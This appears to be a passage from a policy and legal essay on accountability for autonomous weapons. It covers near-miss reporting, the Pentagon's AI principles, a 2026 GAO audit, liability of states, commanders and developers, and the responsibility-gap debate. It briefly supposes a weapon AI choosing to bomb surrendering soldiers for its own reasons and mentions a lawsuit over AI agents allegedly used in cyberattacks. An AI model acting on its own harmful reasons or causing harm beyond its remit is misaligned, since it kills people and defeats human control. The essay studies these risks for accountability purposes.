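The committee's text copies little of this arrangement. The defense secretary, who also has authority over the people reporting, would run the repository, and the section includes no promise of confidentiality. Another part of the text calls for letting operators report concerns about a weapon "without fear of reprisal", but supervised defensive weapons are also exempt from that provision, so it would not help Patriot crews, who have had some of the worst experiences with automation.

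Soldiers have more reasons than pilots not to report mistakes and near misses. Reporting a strike on a bus may mean implicating a friend or commander in a war crime, which is far more serious than a pilot's embarrassment at nearly landing on the wrong runway. The person who receives the report may also write the soldier's next evaluation. A unit that depends on a drone may fear losing it, and a tired crew may not want to fill in a form about an attack that didn't happen. Some near misses also go unreported because nobody was watching when the drone almost attacked.

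An army could encourage honest reports of near misses and malfunctions by protecting the people who make them and sending the reports to a safety office outside the unit's chain of command. It cannot promise immunity for everything, because it has a duty to investigate suspected war crimes. The American services already do something similar after aircraft accidents, when witnesses can speak in confidence to safety investigators who work separately from disciplinary ones. Automatic logs would also help, because a weapon can record an aborted attack whether or not its crew reports it.

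A legal requirement would probably help. GAO found that the Pentagon and three other agencies were not prepared to collect lessons from buying AI because their policies did not require it.

### Which principles an auditor could check

An auditor needs a standard to compare the records with. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and some are much easier to check than others.

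| Principle | What it requires | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI | Whether a named person made each decision, but hardly whether their judgment was "appropriate" |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Whether testers measured errors separately for different groups and places. The principle sets no acceptable level |
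| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods, data and documentation are open to audit | Whether the documents exist, and whether staff can answer questions about them |
| Reliable | The AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing continues throughout its life | Whether actual missions match the stated uses, and whether tests covered the current version |
| Governable | People can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off | Whether trained crews can stop it in a trial, including over a poor link |

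The last two are the easiest to test, and a weapon can clearly fail them. The Senate committee's text contains five duties that closely follow these principles, except that it replaces minimising bias with ensuring "accuracy". Accuracy is easier to measure, but a high overall score can hide errors that mostly affect one kind of vehicle or one group of people.

In May 2021 the department added six tenets for putting the principles into practice. They cover governance, troops' trust in the AI they use, how the department develops and buys it, the requirements for each project, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce. The director of GAO's review told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction. The Pentagon changed the emphasis in its January 2026 AI strategy. Under that strategy, responsible AI should use models free from supplier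 restrictions that might limit lawful military uses, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026.

### The October 2026 audit

That GAO report examined how well the Pentagon was following its own approach. GAO studied the guidance, interviewed officials and surveyed ten parts of the department about ten selected projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The projects included tools for recognising targets, processing surveillance and supporting decisions. KJZZ and Military Times report these results:

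- Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.
- Four of the ten officials said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.
- Six of the ten said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- By April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.
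- In February 2026, three of the ten posts in the office that supports this work were filled.

The survey cannot show how common these problems are. GAO asked about fewer than 3% of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon reported in February 2026, and it did not choose them at random. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The survey also included unfinished projects and projects other than weapons, and the people who answered were describing their own work. Someone else may plan to monitor a system even if the official working on it doesn't know about the plan.

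The survey does support the narrower conclusion that some projects lacked basic features of the department's own approach, and that some of the officials closest to them could not say who would monitor the system later. It is not necessarily a bad sign that six teams had identified risks, since looking for risks is part of their job.

The figures for unfinished efforts and empty posts are counts, not sample estimates, so they are stronger evidence. They still don't show that any weapon is unsafe, and the 64 efforts are unlikely to matter equally. But an office with three people can give little help to 378 projects. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department told GAO they had problems in that period that more cooperation could have eased.

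*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of research on AI governance, notes that logs and automated checks are only inputs to an audit, which also needs a defined scope, authority, independence and a way to fix the problems it finds. GAO is independent because it works for Congress. The Pentagon's AI office is less independent. Since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary, and its responsible AI staff must speed up adoption as well as build trust.

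GAO cannot force the Pentagon to follow its recommendations. It recommended that the department write a charter for the council and address the staffing gaps. The Pentagon agreed to both, although officials said they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation. The department's record on such promises is mixed. GAO reports that the department carried out a recommendation to review its AI strategy regularly, but a recommendation to set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce remained open in September 2025.

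### How much outsiders should see

Armies have good reasons to keep engagement records secret. If a log showed that a drone misses tanks under a certain kind of net, an enemy who obtained it would know to use that net. But secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment, and the families of people killed by a weapon cannot challenge a finding they have never seen. The relatives of the children killed in Minab, for example, still have no published American investigation to dispute.

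Investigators with security clearance need the full records, and Congress needs the investigators' findings. The public could receive yearly counts of incidents, suspensions and completed investigations, and more detail about a fault once engineers have fixed it. The Pentagon's inspector general already publishes redacted reports, such as one on how well the department's AI office governs and buys AI.

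The committee's text is weaker here than one of the bills it drew on. U.S. Senator Kelly's bill would have given the defence committees a classified briefing on the repository's findings twice a year. The committee kept the repository but dropped the briefings, leaving only an annual report on how the Pentagon administers the whole section. Secrecy is a poor reason for the change, because a classified briefing would reveal nothing to an enemy.

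## Holding people and states responsible for unlawful harm

Records can show why a drone attacked a minibus, but a court or government still has to decide who is responsible for the deaths. The victims' families could bring claims against the state whose forces launched the drone, the person who used it, a commander who tolerated crimes by subordinates, or the company that made it. One attack can support several of these claims, each requiring different proof.

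### The state

A claim against a state depends least on any individual's state of mind. The rules come from articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The claimant must show that the conduct is attributable to the state and broke one of its international obligations, as Zigane (2026) explains in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*

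An attack is easy to attribute to a state when its army used the weapon, because armed forces are part of the state. This is true even if software chose the target. Ukrainian investigators can attribute the Zaporizhzhia attack to Russia without knowing which crew launched the drone, although they would need the names to prosecute anyone.

Attributing a violation to a state is much harder if the state gave the drones to a militia. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) requires the state to have had effective control over the operation in which the violation happened. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted "overall control", which can consist of helping to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military action. Zigane prefers this looser test for AI weapons because claimants will rarely be able to prove that a state directed a particular attack. But the ICJ rejected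 it for state responsibility in 2007, so the stronger precedent favours a state that arms a militia.

Even when attribution is clear, the claimant has to prove a breach, and not every civilian death is one. Many lawyers think a reasonable mistake about a target breaks no rule. Zigane moves quickly from the civilian harm caused by Israel's use of AI in Gaza to the conclusion that Israel broke the ban on indiscriminate attacks. To prove that, an investigator would have to establish what the attackers knew and which checks they could have made, as well as the harm.

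Any state may object to a serious breach of humanitarian law, even if it suffered no harm itself, and may respond with lawful measures such as suspending arms exports. Zigane finds that states are reluctant to do this because of alliances and the arms trade. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states consent, and Britain is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that accepts its jurisdiction in advance. Families cannot sue there. If they sue a foreign state in their own country's courts, that state can usually claim immunity for what its armed forces did in war, as the ICJ confirmed in 2012 in a case about Nazi war crimes.

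### The person who used the weapon

A war crime requires a guilty mind, which Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) lists as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Reckless people know that their action may cause a particular harm and accept the risk, while negligent people fail to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. The Yugoslavia tribunal convicted people for reckless attacks on civilians, but ordinary negligence was not enough. The International Criminal Court normally requires more than recklessness. The accused must have meant to cause the harm or known that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

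An honest mistake can therefore kill many people without making anyone a war criminal, and this problem predates autonomous weapons. In October 2015 an American gunship with a human crew destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew mistook it for a nearby building they believed the Taliban held. The US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, and its commanders said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

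Autonomy makes guilt harder to prove, because the mistake may lie in software that the person launching the weapon could not inspect. Justice in Conflict points out that a prosecutor will struggle to show intent, knowledge or recklessness if the weapon misread its sensors or malfunctioned. But someone who programs a drone to target ambulances, or knowingly sends one that cannot tell lorries from buses into a busy town, may well be guilty.

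Lesser charges can cover some of the remaining cases. American military law, for example, punishes negligent homicide and dereliction of duty. These carry less stigma than a war crimes charge, and an army has to be willing to bring them against its own members.

The most serious recent test of the mental element is the UN mission's finding of recklessness in the Minab school strike, which did not involve an autonomous weapon. The mission cannot try anyone, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, though Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over the strike. Even if it did, recklessness might not be enough for a conviction.

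### The commander of guilty subordinates

Command responsibility, which grew out of the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, holds superiors responsible for their subordinates' crimes. A prosecutor must show that the superior had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them.

Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that command responsibility could never cover the acts of an autonomous weapon, because a machine has no guilty mind and so cannot commit a crime for the commander to prevent or punish. That is probably right, but it matters less than it seems, because an officer who launches a drone is using a weapon, not supervising a soldier, and a court can judge that use directly. Command responsibility still applies to a general who learns that officers keep launching drones recklessly over a crowded market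 and does nothing. But if the officers were only mistaken, they committed no crime for which the general could be held responsible.

### The developer

Victims can sue a developer without proving a criminal state of mind. In a negligence claim, they must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Rethinking SLIC, a legal blog, presents such claims as one way around the difficulty of proving criminal guilt.

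In the United States, a company may reply that it built what the government ordered. The Supreme Court recognised this defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), after a Marine helicopter pilot drowned in a crash. The pilot's father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. Under *Boyle*, a supplier is protected from such a claim if:

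- the government approved precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government about the dangers involved.

On 22 April 2026 the US Supreme Court revived a related lawsuit by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Winston Hencely, a soldier, had sued the military contractor Fluor over a 2016 bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan that killed five people and permanently disabled him. The bomber was a Taliban operative who worked for Fluor and had built the bomb at the airfield. The Army blamed the attack mainly on Fluor's poor supervision. Lower courts rejected the suit because it arose from combat activities, but the Supreme Court allowed it to proceed because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct that Hencely complained about.

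The ruling matters for weapon makers because the court also explained how narrow the *Boyle* defence is. The defence generally does not cover stock products, or alleged defects that the government's specifications did not address. A company that sells a ready-made drone with a flawed target recogniser could find it hard to argue that the Pentagon required the flaw.

Foreign civilians would still find it harder to sue than Hencely did. The government itself remains immune from suits over combat activities. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by families of people who died aboard the Iranian airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down. They had sued both the government and companies that built the ship's Aegis system. It is unclear how much of that decision still holds after *Hencely*, which concerned an American soldier and a contractor's supervision of its staff.

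### The responsibility-gap argument

Philosophers ask a further question, which is whether anyone *deserves* blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines can leave nobody to blame:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently.
2. An ordinary machine's operator has control while it works as the manual describes, and its manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the blame falls on the maker.
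3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict everything it will do.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.

Matthias thinks that society cannot realistically give up such machines. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, draws the opposite conclusion about weapons. Sparrow imagines an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. The argument runs as follows:

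1. A war can be just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it. Enemies, and their grieving relatives, are owed at least that much respect.
2. The programmers cannot justly answer for the bombing if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it made choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot justly answer for a choice that no order determined.
4. The machine cannot answer for it either, because punishment requires the capacity to suffer.
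5. Nobody is left, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

### Testing the premises

The most doubtful claim is that commanders cannot answer for what they cannot predict. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) takes up Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers, who make choices but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. Adults who arm children and send them to fight are responsible for the killings that follow, even though they don't control each shot. Similarly, a commander who releases a weapon without understanding it is responsible for taking that risk.

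Civil law supports this reply. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harm needs to be foreseeable only in kind, not in its exact details. Someone who knows that an AI system behaves unpredictably can hardly use that as an excuse.

But the reply works only when the commander was careless in releasing the weapon. A commander who studied good test results and set tight limits has not been negligent. Even a careless commander may lack the mental state required for a war crime.

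Matthias's premise about learning does not apply to a weapon whose software stays fixed after release. Sparrow accepts that if autonomy means only that a weapon is somewhat unpredictable, the weapon resembles artillery, and the officer who orders its use is responsible when it goes astray. Sparrow's full argument applies only to machines that act for reasons of their own, so it does not cover a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank.

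Another reply is that several people can share responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already distributes it. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States takes a similar position in Geneva, placing accountability on commanders, operators and the people who design or approve the weapon. GIGA thinks that spreading responsibility this widely creates a responsibility gap, because nobody understands or controls enough of the system to be guilty.

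Sharing responsibility works best when each person has a definite duty. If a tester must check the weapon at dusk and doesn't, the tester has clearly failed. If nobody had that duty, the engineer, the approving official and the commander may each have made a small mistake. Criminal law does not combine three people's minor mistakes into one serious crime. A state, however, can pay compensation for the harm those mistakes cause together.

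The premise that someone must be able to answer for every death is also open to challenge. Simpson and Müller compare a weapon with a bridge that engineers built to a sensible standard. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Sparrow accepts that blameless accidents happen in war and objects only to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. They therefore disagree partly about how often nobody would be responsible, and there is no public data on that.

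Simpson and Müller mainly ask whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and they think governments have a duty to regulate its reliability. Their question is better than asking whether someone is to blame for every death, but fairness is a demanding standard. Unlike people who drive across a bridge, civilians near a target often get no benefit from the drone that puts them at risk, and nobody asks them what error rate they would accept.

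The gap in criminal guilt is therefore real, but it is narrower than Sparrow suggests and not unique to autonomous weapons. Autonomy can widen it, because one faulty target recogniser may make the same mistake in thousands of drones without anyone being criminally guilty.

### One ambulance, three versions

Suppose an army sends a drone at dusk to search a road for armoured troop carriers. The drone mistakes an ambulance for one and kills four people.

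In one version, the army's testers had warned the commander that the drone mistakes one ambulance in five for a troop carrier in poor light. The commander also knew that about five ambulances used the road each evening, but launched the drone. In another, the developer had found the same fault but removed the results from its report to the army, and the army's own reasonable tests missed the fault. In the last, thorough tests at dusk had found that the drone mistakes one ambulance in 1,000, reconnaissance had just found the road clear, and everyone followed the approved procedure. A diverted ambulance then arrived unexpectedly.

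| | Commander ignored a warning | Developer concealed the fault | Everyone followed a sound procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Responsible: it failed to take feasible precautions | Uncertain: it may argue that the mistake was reasonable | Probably not responsible under present law |
| Commander who launched the drone | Possibly guilty of a war crime | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| That commander's superior | Liable if they knew or should have known of such crimes and did nothing | Not liable | Not liable |
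| Developer | Probably not liable, if it had disclosed the fault | Strongest case for civil liability; possible fraud charges | Probably not liable |
| Key evidence | Messages and witnesses showing that the commander read the warning and knew about the ambulances | The deleted results, internal messages, and a test showing that this fault caused the attack | Complete test, approval and mission records |

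Whether the commander is convicted could depend on which court hears the case. If each of the five ambulances independently has a one-in-five chance of triggering an attack, the chance that the drone attacks one of them is 67%, provided it finds no real troop carrier first. Launching the drone despite that risk looks reckless. But a defence lawyer at the International Criminal Court could argue that knowing of a 67% risk is not the same as knowing that the harm *will* occur.

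The developer that hid the fault would have trouble using the *Boyle* defence, because it never warned the government. Fraud charges might be easier to prove than complicity in a war crime, since prosecutors would only have to show that the company deceived its customer. The families might still not win damages if an American court decided that the company owed no duty to foreign civilians in a combat zone.

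When everyone followed a sound procedure, the army has to be able to prove it, because otherwise outsiders have only its word that nobody was to blame. The same defence is weaker if the failure happens again, because the army knows about the defect after the first attack. A commander who launches the same drone in the same conditions a week later, before engineers have investigated, is closer to one who ignored a warning.

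Even an excellent procedure produces victims if an army uses it often enough. If 10,000 missions each encounter one ambulance, an error rate of one in 1,000 means about ten attacks on ambulances. The officials who approved that error rate could predict roughly how many attacks would occur, even though no commander could predict which ambulances would be attacked. Under present law, the families of all ten crews may have no right to compensation.

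### Naming an officer before release

An army could require every mission order to name the officer who is accountable for the weapon. The April 2026 summary by the chair of the UN expert group, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, called for autonomous weapons to operate under "a responsible chain of command and control". Champagne and Tonkens go further in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggesting that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does.

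Requiring a named officer to sign for an attack would stop officials from blaming one another afterward, and it would give that officer a strong reason to ask about faults beforehand. An officer can fairly agree to explain an attack to the victims' families, or to lose a command over it. But signing does not make an officer guilty of a crime they did not commit, and a court should not imprison an innocent officer just to have someone to blame.

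Naming an officer as responsible for a launch is fair only if that officer sees the weapon's test results and can refuse to launch. Otherwise, the army could name a captain to protect the generals who bought the weapon and set the schedule. The senior officials who accepted the weapon's error rate should therefore be named too.

### Making the state pay

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) begins by noting that nobody is liable for unintended, lawful harm in war, however many civilians suffer it. A tort is a wrong for which the law requires compensation, not punishment. Crootof first proposed "war torts" for serious violations by autonomous weapons. The state would be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Crootof later broadened the idea.

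Strict liability would also encourage an army to use a dangerous weapon less, because each extra mission would add to the damages it can expect to pay. Under a negligence rule, a careful army pays nothing, however often it uses the weapon.

The strength of this incentive depends on the size of the payments. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to families of those who died on the Iranian airliner, or about $213,000 for each of the 290 dead. After the Kunduz attack, it offered families about $6,000 per death. Suppose 1% of a drone's attacks are wrong and each wrong attack kills four people. Liability would then add about $8,500 to the expected cost of every attack at $213,000 per death, but $240 at $6,000 per death. The larger amount might make a commander hesitate to use a cheap drone.

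One objection is that strict liability for autonomous weapons alone would be arbitrary. If an autonomous drone destroyed a family's house by mistake, the family would receive money, while neighbours hit by a stray artillery shell might receive nothing. The rule could also push armies towards less accurate weapons that don't carry this liability. Covering all weapons would remove both problems, but it would cost states far more and make them less likely to agree to it.

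States may be more willing to pay than to admit wrongdoing. The United States settled the airliner case without accepting legal liability, and it has often made voluntary payments to civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan. But these payments depend on the goodwill of the army that caused the harm. A treaty could give victims a right to compensation and create a tribunal to hear their claims, though the states most likely to use autonomous weapons have the least reason to join.

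A no-fault fund would be easier to run. Families would only have to show that an attack had killed or injured someone or destroyed their property, and would not have to wait for investigators to understand the software. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of blameless accidents. But victims of war are usually not from the society whose taxpayers paid for the weapon, so a national scheme would have to cover foreigners. The fund should also be able to recover its money from a reckless army or a dishonest developer, so that they still pay for their own misconduct.

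### Duties on developers

Governments could require a developer to disclose every known recognition fault, keep the raw test results, and warn customers about faults it discovers after the sale. The law could also make the developer liable to victims if it hides a fault, whatever its contract says. These duties are practical because they concern what the developer knew and do not require it to predict everything the weapon might do.

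Greater liability will probably raise prices. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were likely to reconsider risk and contract pricing after *Hencely*. A higher price is reasonable if it pays for better testing. But if the government agrees to cover a company's damages, taxpayers will pay and the company will have less reason to be careful.

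A lawsuit unrelated to weapons may help to define the care that developers owe. On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation after alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models and agents. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If the case reaches judgment, it could show what precautions a court expects from a company whose software may act in ways the company did not intend. A court would still have to decide whether such a company owes the same care to people in a war zone.
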